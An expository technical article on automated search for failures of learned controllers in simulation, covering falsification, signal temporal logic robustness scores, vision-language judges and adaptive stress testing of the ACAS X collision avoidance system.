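# Searching simulations for unanticipated failures of learned controllers

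## Learned controllers, simulators and the search for failures

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a program, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. Engineers train it instead of writing its rules by hand. Policies now keep humanoid robots upright, fly racing drones and move robot arms. Many are trained in a simulator, a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings would behave. Such a policy may pass thousands of simulated tests and still fall when a weak push, a slippery patch of floor and a late sensor reading coincide. Since about 2010, engineers have developed methods that automatically search a simulator for such combinations. It is less clear how often these methods find failures that nobody foresaw, because the search usually runs in the simulator used to train the policy, or in one with the same errors.

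### How a policy learns in simulation

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. At each time step $t$ the policy $\pi$ receives an observation $o_t$ and returns an action $a_t = \pi(o_t)$. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward, a number that engineers design to be high when the robot does its task and low when it falls or strains its joints. Training adjusts the network towards the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, use, the goal is

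$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, $R$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over runs, and this average is one reason why rare failures survive training. If one run in 100,000 contains a combination that costs the policy its whole return, the average drops by a thousandth of one percent, and training barely corrects for it.

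Walking policies are trained in simulation because training on physical robots is slow and breaks them. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions. On a physical robot, that would take months of continuous operation, with a person standing by to reset it after each fall. A modern simulator runs thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor. In *AGILE*, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) report that training a policy to walk over rough ground on the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, took about ten hours on a single such processor.

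Imitation learning uses recorded behavior to train a controller. In behavior cloning, its simplest form, the network is trained to match the actions in a set of demonstrations. Researchers working on humanoid robots often combine imitation with reinforcement learning by rewarding the simulated robot for following a recorded human movement. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, includes a motion-tracking policy that carried out a 43-second whole-body movement on a real robot, running at fifty control steps a second.

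Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy trained in a single fixed world may perform very well in simulation simply by exploiting inaccuracies in the model. The most common remedy is domain randomization, in which the training program repeatedly draws new values for the simulator's parameters so that the policy has to work across many versions of the world. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which changes lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which changes quantities such as masses, joint friction and contact forces. Zhao and colleagues vary masses, contact parameters and actuator delays, add sensor noise and push the robot around. But the simulator's equations stay the same. *World Models* (2026) points out that domain randomization works within one physics engine, whose structural assumptions may be wrong.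 For example, if the engine treats every limb as perfectly rigid, changing the parameters will not make a limb bend.

The obvious place to test a trained policy is the simulator where it learned. The robot model and terrain are already there, a simulated fall damages nothing, and engineers can repeat a run exactly, which Aljalbout and colleagues call impossible with real robots. To move the policy to another simulator, engineers have to match the joint order, rebuild the buffer of past observations and rescale the actions. Zhao and colleagues describe how mistakes in these steps introduce silent bugs.

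Some teams rerun a trained policy in a different simulator as a last check before hardware. Zhao and colleagues train in Isaac Lab and repeat their tests in MuJoCo, which has a different physics engine. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes replays in MuJoCo and then in a further simulator, Webots. *E2E-Fly* (2026) does the same for quadrotors, partly to expose biases specific to one simulator. These tests rerun a finished policy but don't search for the conditions that would make it fail.

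### The testing loop

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes simulated safety testing as a loop. The system under test is the controller, together with any perception and hardware models that run alongside it. It acts in an environment, which includes the terrain, other vehicles or people, and the physics. An adversary, which here means only the search algorithm, sets the disturbances, such as a push in one second, a sensor error in the next, the friction of the floor, or the moves of another car. The specification states precisely what the system must never do or must always achieve. At the end of a run, a checker determines whether the system met the specification, and the search uses the result to choose its next disturbances.

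A run turns a sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x} = [x_1, \ldots, x_T]$ into a sequence of states $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$. The run fails when $\mathbf{s} \notin \psi$, where $\psi$ is the specification, and passes otherwise. For aircraft, Corso and colleagues give the example that two planes must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. For a walking robot, the specification might be that the torso never touches the ground. The function $f$ contains both the controller and the simulator. Corso and colleagues hold both fixed, so the disturbances alone determine the outcome.

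Searching for failures is difficult because there are so many possible sequences of disturbances. Ten possible disturbances at each of twenty time steps give $10^{20}$ sequences, and a computer that simulated a billion runs a second would need more than three thousand years to try them all. The number is larger in practice because disturbances are continuous and runs are longer.

Most of the methods treat the system under test as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Corso and colleagues apply the term to any system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A large neural network counts as a black box even when its owner can read every weight, because the weights don't help anyone predict when the robot will fall. Black-box testing also lets an outside body examine a controller whose maker will not disclose how it works.

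### Sampling, scripts, proof and search

The simplest way to look for failures is to draw disturbances at random and count the runs that fail. Random testing requires no assumption about what will go wrong, and if the draws follow real operating conditions, the share of failed runs estimates the real failure rate, to the extent that the simulator is accurate. It is slow when failures are rare. A failure that occurs once in a million runs takes a million runs to appear, on average.

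Engineers therefore write scenarios by hand as well. Zhao and colleagues run their humanoid policies through scripted sequences, such as a sweep over walking speeds or a ramp in body height, because random runs tend to measure average performance and can obscure joint-limit violations or jerky motor commands that would damage hardware. Scripted tests are the same every time, so a developer can tell whether a new version is worse than the last, but they cover only the situations their author thought of.

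Formal verification tries to prove that every possible run of a mathematical model, from a given set of starting states, satisfies the specification. One common technique, reachability analysis, computes an outer bound on all the states the system could reach and checks that the bound contains no unsafe states. If the bound is too loose, the proof fails even for a safe controller, and with neural networks the looseness tends to accumulate from step to step. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that reachability methods that propagate sets of states through the network have been demonstrated mostly in small simulated domains, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. A proof also applies only to the model, so one that assumes rigid limbs does not cover a robot whose limbs flex.

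Falsification searches for a single violation of the specification instead of trying to prove that none exists. The search runs the simulator, scores how close the run came to a violation, and then tries disturbances that should score lower. The score is usually a robustness value, which is negative when the run violates the specification. One counterexample shows that the simulated system can fail. If the search finds none, a failure may still exist in a region it never tried, and Manganaris and colleagues state explicitly that falsification then offers no guarantee of correctness. However, falsification needs only a simulator and a score, and it works on networks far too large for any current proof method.

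The method comes from control engineering, where researchers built tools to search for inputs that made control software violate its requirements. Alexandre Donzé published one in 2010, and Yashwanth Annapureddy and colleagues published another in 2011. An overview by the Stanford AI Lab cites 2015 work by Ritchie Lee and colleagues, who searched for failures of an airborne collision avoidance system without access to its internal state. By 2018, Mark Koren and colleagues had applied the approach to driving policies, and Jonathan Uesato and colleagues were looking for catastrophic failures of trained agents.

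### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues divide the field by what the search has to deliver. Falsification asks for any failure at all:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \ \text{ such that } \ f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

Most-likely failure analysis adds a disturbance model $p(\mathbf{x})$, a probability distribution that says how likely each sequence of disturbances is in operation, and asks for the failure with the highest value:

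$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}}\; p(\mathbf{x}) \ \text{ such that } \ f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

Failure probability estimation asks how often the system fails overall:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim p}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a failed run and 0 for any other, so that the average is simply the share of failures.

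Suppose exactly three sequences of disturbances topple a robot: a violent shove with probability one in a billion, a moderate push on a wet floor with probability one in 100,000, and a sensor dropout on a slope with probability one in a million. Falsification succeeds if it finds any of the three. Most-likely failure analysis must find the push on the wet floor. Failure probability estimation must return the sum, about 1.1 in 100,000, so it has to account for every failure that contributes substantially to the total.

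Falsification does not need a disturbance model, but without one it may produce counterexamples of no practical interest, such as a failure caused by a gale inside a warehouse. The other two tasks depend on $p(\mathbf{x})$, which engineers build from expert judgment or recorded data. Both sources are weakest on rare events, where most of the interesting failures lie. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure, so it also depends on $p(\mathbf{x})$.

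### Three kinds of unanticipated failure

"Unanticipated" covers several situations, and a simulated search deals with them very differently.

A failure can lie *inside the search*. The engineers listed pushes, floor friction and sensor delay as disturbances and gave each a range, but nobody noticed that a light push from the left makes the robot fall when friction is low and the delay is long. A search algorithm can find this failure without further human help because only the combination of disturbances is new.

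A failure can lie *outside the search* even if the simulator could produce it. For example, the simulator may be able to model a ten-kilogram load on the robot's back when the search only allows loads of up to five. Or the specification may prohibit falling but omit joint limits, so a run that would wreck a motor counts as a pass. More computing time won't reveal these failures. Someone has to suspect that something is missing, then widen a range or add a requirement.

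A failure can also lie *outside the simulator*. Aljalbout and colleagues list many effects that simulators usually leave out. For example, a motor's torque depends on the supply voltage, and a battery's voltage drops under sudden load. Few simulators model this, so a real robot can run short of torque in the same fast movement that saved it in simulation. The list also includes worn gears, heat, filters hidden in the motor firmware, and the safe-stop routines that take over when radio packets go missing. No setting of the available disturbances reproduces these mechanisms.

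An engineer who knows about batteries can bring the failure into the search by adding a battery model or, as a rough substitute, letting the search weaken the motors at random. But somebody has then foreseen the cause, if not its consequences. The term "unknown unknown", meaning a failure condition that nobody had listed as a possibility, fits the battery missing from the simulation better than it fits the unlucky combination of push, friction and delay.

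The car industry has a related vocabulary in ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), a standard for hazards that arise although no part has broken, for example when an automatic braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The standard applies only to road vehicles, but its categories are useful more widely. It sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behavior and whether the developers know of them. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, summarize the resulting duties. Developers must explicitly evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios and reduce it by changing the function. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. One available method is to vary scenario parameters, systematically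 or at random, to try to find unknown scenarios.

The standard, which covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), does not specify how to generate those scenarios. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) reviewed 159 articles on scenario generation and concluded that existing techniques did not meet the standard's requirements. They also noted that the standard provides no measure of whether a set of scenarios is good enough.

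All three kinds of unanticipated failure (inside the search, outside the search and outside the simulator) start out among ISO's unknown hazardous scenarios. ISO's division depends on what the developers know, whereas these three kinds depend on what a simulated search can reach. Finding a counterexample moves a failure from unknown to known, but only if the failure was inside the search. The standard also requires manufacturers to define, before release, a process for monitoring their vehicles on the road for hazards discovered later.

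## Turning a safety requirement into a number to minimize

Suppose a search algorithm has simulated two pushes against a walking robot, one from the left and one from the right, and the robot stayed upright both times. If the checker returns only "pass", the search can only pick the next push at random. If the checker also returns how close the torso came to the ground, say 5 centimeters for the left push and 40 for the right, the search can try harder pushes from the left to look for one that makes the robot fall.

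When the specification is only that two vehicles must not collide, engineers often minimize the miss distance, according to Corso and colleagues. This is the distance between the vehicles at their closest approach, and adaptive stress testing includes it in its reward. Other specifications are harder to reduce to one number. "A robot that picks up a load must stay below walking pace until it has put the load down" contains a condition, a limit and a duration, and it isn't obvious which number measures how close the robot came to breaking it.

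### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for specifications about quantities that change over time, such as speed or height. Its smallest formulas compare one quantity with a threshold. Larger formulas are built from these using "not", "and", "or" and three temporal operators. "Always" requires a formula to hold at every moment, "eventually" requires it to hold at some moment, and "until" requires one formula to hold up to the moment another becomes true. Each temporal operator can have a time window. Corso and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a vehicle come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds, written $\Diamond_{[0,100]}(d_{\text{goal}} < 10)$.

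For a given run, every formula is true or false and also has a robustness value $\rho$. A program computes $\rho$ for the smallest formulas first, then for the larger formulas built from them. The rules below follow *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025), with slightly simplified notation.

| Formula | Robustness value at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| $x > c$ | $x_t - c$ |
| not $\psi$ | $-\rho(\psi, t)$ |
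| $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ | $\min(\rho(\psi_1, t),\ \rho(\psi_2, t))$ |
| $\psi_1$ or $\psi_2$ | $\max(\rho(\psi_1, t),\ \rho(\psi_2, t))$ |
| always $\psi$ | $\min_{t' \ge t}\ \rho(\psi, t')$ |
| eventually $\psi$ | $\max_{t' \ge t}\ \rho(\psi, t')$ |
| $\psi_1$ until $\psi_2$ | $\max_{t' \ge t}\ \min\left(\rho(\psi_2, t'),\ \min_{t \le t'' \le t'} \rho(\psi_1, t'')\right)$ |

An "and" needs every part to hold, so its margin is the minimum of its parts' margins. "Always" also takes the minimum, because it is an "and" over all moments. "Or" and "eventually" need only one part to hold, so they take the maximum. For "until", the program goes through each moment $t'$ at which $\psi_2$ might hold and takes the smaller of $\psi_2$'s margin at $t'$ and $\psi_1$'s lowest margin up to then. The margin for "until" is the largest of these values.

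*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the rules with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The robustness value is 120 minus the top speed in that time. With one throttle setting the car reached 119.6, for a value of about 0.4, and with another it reached 120.2, for a value of about −0.2. A pass/fail checker would not have distinguished the run at 119.6 from one that stayed far below the limit.

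### Two aircraft

The aircraft specification, with its limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, combines several of these rules:

$$\text{always not}\,(d_h < 500 \ \text{and}\ d_v < 100).$$

The margins of the two comparisons are $500 - d_h$ and $100 - d_v$. "And" takes the smaller of them. "Not" flips the sign, which turns the minimum into a maximum, and "always" takes the smallest result over time:

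$$\rho = \min_t\ \max\left(d_h(t) - 500,\ d_v(t) - 100\right).$$

Suppose a short run contains three moments.

| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | $d_h - 500$ | $d_v - 100$ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 40 | 400 | −60 | 400 |
| 450 | 160 | −50 | 60 | 60 |
| 600 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

The smallest number in the last column is 60, so the run is safe. If the planes had been only 70 feet apart vertically at the middle moment, the entry there would have been $\max(-50, -30) = -30$, and the run would have violated the safety requirement.

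The value also ranks failures, with a lower value meaning a worse failure. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) uses it this way for trained controllers. But the ranking depends on the units. In the formula, 30 feet of height counts the same as 30 feet of horizontal distance, though a pilot might consider one more serious than the other.

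### How the score can misdirect a search

Units cause more problems when a formula combines quantities of very different sizes. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives the example of a car that must travel faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The value at each moment is $\max(4000 - \text{rpm},\ \text{speed} - 20)$. The engine term can reach the thousands but the speed term only the tens, so a change in speed often doesn't affect the score. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make this worse, even though the car would behave the same way.

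One remedy is normalization, which divides each quantity by its range. Corso and colleagues point out that engineers may not know the range in advance. Similar scales also don't guarantee a good search. Zhang and colleagues tested the specification that speed stay below 135 and engine speed below 4,780, on a car model in which no input can push the engine past its limit. Breach, a tool that Alexandre Donzé published in 2010, found a violation in 10 of 30 attempts. Multiplying all speeds by ten brought the two terms to a similar size, but Breach then found no violations because it searched for violations of the engine limit. When Zhang and colleagues divided the speeds by 100, the speed term was nearly always the minimum, and Breach succeeded in 29 attempts.

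Their own method keeps the two terms separate and treats the choice between them as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler learns which slot machine pays best while playing. In each round, the algorithm picks one term, takes an optimization step on that term alone, and records as its reward the fraction by which the term's score has fallen so far. Because this fraction has no units, the algorithm can compare terms measured on different scales. It favors the term with the better record but keeps returning to the other. On the same specification, it succeeded in 27 to 30 of 30 attempts at every scale.

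Minima and maxima also have sharp corners. The value of the aircraft run depends on one distance at one moment. Moving the planes closer together at another moment changes nothing until that moment becomes the worst, and then the slope jumps. This hampers optimizers that follow slopes. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) therefore introduced smooth approximations, so that a program can compute how the score responds to changes throughout the run. One approximation that Kapoor and colleagues list is

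$$\widetilde{\min}(x_1, \ldots, x_N) = -\frac{1}{\tau} \log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\tau x_i},$$

which approaches the true minimum as $\tau$ grows. For the safe aircraft run, with its values of 400, 60 and 100, $\tau = 0.05$ gives about 57. With $\tau = 0.005$ the result is −79, which would wrongly mark the run as a violation. Another common approximation, a weighted average that favors small values, errs in the opposite direction. At $\tau = 0.005$ it gives the unsafe run a score of +42. A search can use a smooth score for direction, but it needs the exact rules to confirm a counterexample.

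*ScanSTL* (2026) computes exact scores and their gradients using memory that grows in proportion to the length of the run, whereas STLCG++ can need memory that grows with the square of the length for "always" and the cube for "until". But these gradients are useful only if they can also be propagated back through the simulator and the controller. This isn't possible in black-box testing, so most falsification tools use optimizers that don't need gradients.

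Those optimizers still need the score to change when the disturbances change. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) gives a specification that prohibits a certain sequence of speeds and gears. A gear is a whole number from 1 to 4, so the score is constant over large regions of the search space. As a result, CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary optimizer, almost always stops immediately. The proposed remedy is to explore the system's possible behaviors without relying on the score. Robot specifications can have the same problem when they include yes-or-no signals, such as whether a foot is touching the ground.

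Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the search more information than the score. Their program shows a language model the specification, the names of the inputs and outputs, recent runs, and the moment that determined each score, and the model proposes the next input. The method came first or joint first on 14 of 21 benchmark specifications against the best tools from a 2025 competition, and on six it found a violation in the first simulation every time. For the car's speed limit, a small model needed 25 simulations on average when it received only numbers, and 1.4 when it was given the specification and the names. However, the car breaks the limit at full throttle with no braking, which any engineer would try first, so this result is weak evidence that the method finds unforeseen failures. On two of the gear specifications, the language model found no violation in ten runs of up to 100 simulations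 each. FReaK, a tool that fits a simplified model to the system and searches that model, needed fewer than ten simulations on average.

Many industrial specifications provide no score. In *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), some of them at Volvo, work with block diagrams that output 1 while the system meets the specification and 0 when it does not. They translate the diagrams into STL automatically, using templates to keep the formulas readable, because a literal translation of one engine-speed limit over ten seconds ran to more than 31,000 characters. They also note that logically equivalent formulas can have different robustness values, so the wording of a specification can change which simulations a search tries.

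### Behavior that nobody thought to forbid

Even a well-behaved score measures only what the specification mentions. The aircraft formula contains only two distances, so a run passes as long as the planes stay apart, even if the avoidance system dives hard enough to injure passengers. A search that minimizes this score will tend to move away from such dives, because the large separation gives them a high score. A walking robot that freezes on the spot also satisfies "never fall" by a wide margin. Adding "eventually reach the goal" catches the freezing, but somebody has to think of adding it. The negated training reward failed as a catch-all objective for finding bad behavior in work on a walking robot that a later section covers.

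In software testing, the oracle problem is the lack of a reliable way to decide whether a test passed. It is severe for robots and cars because many actions can be acceptable in the same situation. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) note that human experts sometimes disagree about the correct maneuver, and that it is generally infeasible to write every nuance of safe behavior into fixed rules.

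### Verdicts without a complete specification

Differential testing runs the same inputs through two versions of a system and flags any difference in behavior. The tester doesn't have to define correct behavior, but a flagged difference may be an improvement. Adaptive stress testing also has a differential form.

Metamorphic testing checks that related inputs give outputs that are related in the expected way. In an example from Yousefizadeh and colleagues, a tester who doesn't know the value of $\sin(x)$ can still check that a program returns the same result for $x$ and $x + 2\pi$. For a driving system, the relation might be that the car slows down when fog reduces visibility. For a symmetrical walking robot, it might be that mirroring a push also mirrors the stumble that follows.

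Their tool, CoCoMagic, searches for cases in which two versions of a driving system break such a relation to different degrees. It evolves traffic scenarios together with changes to them, such as fog or an extra pedestrian, and runs both versions with and without the change. If $E$ is the extent to which a version breaks the relation beyond a set tolerance, the search maximizes

$$\text{Diff} = \left|\max(E_{\text{new}}, 0) - \max(E_{\text{old}}, 0)\right|.$$

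Suppose a harmless change to the scenery should leave the car's speed the same to within 2 km/h on average. If the old version's speed shifts by 1 km/h and the new version's by 8, then $E_{\text{old}} = -1$, $E_{\text{new}} = 6$ and Diff is 6. The search can maximize Diff without anyone specifying the right speed. In tests on Interfuser, a neural driving system, in the Carla simulator, CoCoMagic found more distinct severe differences than the baseline search methods. But if both versions shift by 8 km/h, Diff is zero, so the search misses a fault that the new version inherited unchanged. People also have to write the relations, which often takes considerable expertise, and automating that work is still an open problem.

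Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can judge a run from its video without a formula. Robotics researchers already use them to reward policies, filter training data and decide whether a robot should try again. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests how reliable these judges are on 2,197 attempts by robot arms, collected from twelve real-world and two simulated sources. About three quarters of the failures were not staged. Thirteen models used the instruction and the recording to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model judges correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

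The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but little better than chance when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. On contact-rich assembly, no model exceeded 0.60. Five models built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to report success, though Navasardyan and colleagues based this finding on the written reasoning of only one model. Cropping the images to the decisive region raised the best judge's score by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. The benchmark covers only tabletop arms with simple grippers, not humanoids.

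When failures are rare, a judge with this error rate produces mostly false alarms. If a judge classified 77 percent of successes and 77 percent of failures correctly, and 100 of 100,000 simulated runs failed, it would flag 77 of the failures along with about 23,000 successful runs. A search that optimized the judge's verdict would also tend to collect runs that the judge misclassifies. In a simulator, a program can read positions and contact forces directly, so a video judge would be most useful for detecting problems that nobody wrote a check for. FailBench tests only whether a judge can tell if the arm completed the instructed task, so a high score would not show that the judge detects other problems, such as a glass the arm knocked over on the way.

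## Adaptive stress testing and the aircraft collision avoidance study

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely failure. Likelihood matters because a search with enough freedom can make almost any two aircraft collide, for example by having one pilot dive at the other in the last few seconds. Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced the method in 2015. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller account and includes tests on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

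### Rewarding likely failures

AST turns the search into a reinforcement learning problem. The system under test stays fixed, and a separate learning agent controls its surroundings. At each time step the agent picks a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or a change in another pilot's course. The simulator then advances by one step, and the agent receives a reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends safely} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

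Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus of zero or more, $d$ is the miss distance, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the disturbance model assigns to the disturbance $x_t$ in the current state $s_t$. The logarithm of a probability is zero for an event that is certain and becomes more negative as the event becomes rarer, so rarer disturbances reduce the agent's reward more.

The logarithm is needed because reinforcement learning maximizes a sum, whereas the probability of a path is the product of its step probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the path with the highest sum of log probabilities is also the most probable.

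| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Sum of natural logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| Path B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.00025 | −8.3 |

Path A is four times as likely as path B, so it has the higher sum of log probabilities. An agent that summed the raw probabilities would score path A at 0.3 and path B at 1.001, and would pick the less likely path.

The failure bonus $R_E$ and the miss-distance penalty have to be large enough to outweigh the penalty for rare disturbances. Suppose $R_E$ is 0. A safe run with ordinary flying might score −3 for its disturbances and −600 for a miss distance of 600 feet, while a run with rarer maneuvers that ends in a failure scores −40, so the agent favors the failure. If the simulator measured the miss distance in kilometers, the safe run would score about −3.2, and the agent would favor it instead.

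AST gives every failure the same bonus, regardless of severity. Once the agent has found a failure, it can improve its score only by finding a more likely one, whereas a search that minimizes a robustness value keeps looking for worse violations. An AST agent can also learn which disturbance at one moment makes a failure easier to reach later in the run, while Bayesian optimization usually treats all the disturbances of a run as a single input.

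### Seeds instead of states

Lee and colleagues obtained ACAS X from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a compiled program. It kept an internal memory from one step to the next, which the testers could neither read nor set. A search often has to return to a promising moment in a run and try a different continuation. It normally does this by loading a saved state of the simulator, but here part of the state was hidden.

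Their solution has the agent pick a seed at each time step instead of a disturbance. A seed is the starting value from which a program computes random numbers, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model, advances one step, and returns the likelihood of that disturbance, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance. Replaying the same seeds in the same order reproduces the run exactly, so a list of seeds can stand in for the hidden state.

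The agent searches with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that builds a tree of possible choices and spends most of its effort on the branches that have scored best. Each node of the tree is a list of seeds, and each branch adds one more seed. An iteration begins at the start of the encounter and follows branches down the tree. At a node $n$, the algorithm picks the seed $z$ with the highest value of

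$$Q_{n,z} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln V_n}{V_{n,z}}}.$$

$Q_{n,z}$ is the average total reward that has followed this choice, $V_n$ counts the visits to the node, and $V_{n,z}$ counts how often the algorithm has tried the seed there. The second term is larger for seeds the algorithm has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets the term's weight. When the algorithm reaches a list of seeds that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node and completes the run with random seeds. It then updates the average reward for every choice along the path.

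There are far too many seeds to try them all. If the algorithm picked a new one at every visit, it would never return to any seed often enough to estimate its value. A rule called progressive widening therefore lets a node that has been visited $V_n$ times add a new seed only while it has fewer than $k\,V_n^{\alpha}$ of them. Otherwise, the algorithm must choose among the seeds already tried there. With the values that Lee and colleagues used, $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a node may have about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 177 after 1,000.

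The random completions are ordinary simulations, because random seeds produce disturbances at the rates given by the disturbance model. The best failure often occurs in one of these completions, outside the tree, so the algorithm keeps a separate record of the best run so far.

This method works with almost any simulator that lets testers set the seed, but neighboring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. If a certain turn nearly causes a collision, the algorithm can't choose a slightly sharper one and can only try more seeds.

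### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

The FAA developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system that large transport and cargo aircraft must carry in the United States and many other countries. Both systems track nearby aircraft and issue advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not descend", typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. They also exchange messages with other aircraft so two planes don't both climb or both descend.

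ACAS X uses logic that its developers computed by optimizing against a probabilistic model of aircraft encounters, not a neural network. As with a learned controller, nobody wrote its rules one by one, and its behavior in rare situations can surprise the people who built it. But it was optimized for a much narrower task than walking or grasping, so the results do not show how well AST would work on a robot's policy.

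For two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues took the starting positions and the likelihood of each maneuver from a statistical model based on radar data from the whole US airspace. The agent controlled how the pilots flew when they had no advice to follow. After ACAS X issued advice, the simulated pilots carried on as before for five seconds and then followed its vertical instruction perfectly. They responded to any later change in the advice after three seconds. The sensors had no noise, so the agent searched only over the pilots' maneuvers.

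The search found near mid-air collisions (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The three-aircraft encounters started with the planes on a circle, heading for its center. These shares are not failure rates, because the planes started in risky positions and the agent then searched for maneuvers that would cause a near mid-air collision. In about six million random simulations based on the same airspace model, the probability of a near mid-air collision with a later prototype was about 1.7 in 10,000.

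In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues ran tree search and plain random sampling on a laptop under the same time limits. Random sampling found no near mid-air collisions in 100 encounters at any limit. Tree search found more as the limit rose.

Lee and colleagues then sorted the failures by hand. In several two-aircraft encounters, the planes crossed in altitude during the pilots' response delay. In one, ACAS X advised a pilot to climb, but by the time the pilot reacted, the plane was below the other one, so the climb brought them closer together. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilot again needed time to respond, and the near mid-air collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. The planes were also turning towards each other, which left less time to separate them. Most of the failures had several causes like this. An engineer could have listed each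 of these maneuvers beforehand without foreseeing their combined effect.

### Failures of one system only

Before replacing TCAS with ACAS X, the FAA needed to know whether there were encounters that the old system handled safely and the new one did not. Differential AST searches for such cases. It runs two copies of the simulator in parallel, identical except that one contains the system under test, A, and the other contains the baseline, B. Both receive the same seeds, so the simulated pilots make the same moves until the two systems give different advice. In simplified notation, the total reward is

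$$R_E\,(F_A - F_B) - d_A\,(1 - F_A) + d_B\,(1 - F_B) + \sum_t \left(\log p_t^A + \log p_t^B\right),$$

where $F_A$ and $F_B$ equal 1 if the respective system fails and 0 if it doesn't. The agent scores best when it finds a likely encounter in which A fails and B keeps the planes far apart. The tree search itself needs no changes, because the pair of simulators accepts seeds and returns a single reward, just as one simulator does.

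In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters. Each search took three hours on one processor, so the full set took about eleven months of processor time. They kept the ten best runs from each encounter. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near mid-air collision with ACAS X that did not occur with TCAS, and these came from ten starting situations. When they reversed the roles of the two systems, they found 39 runs in which only TCAS failed, from 22 starting situations.

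Counting starting situations is better than counting runs, since runs from the same situation may be variants of one failure. ACAS X did better than TCAS by both counts, as it did in the random simulations, where it reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17 to 54 percent. However, the agent steered the stress-test runs towards failure, so the counts cannot measure how much safer one system is than the other.

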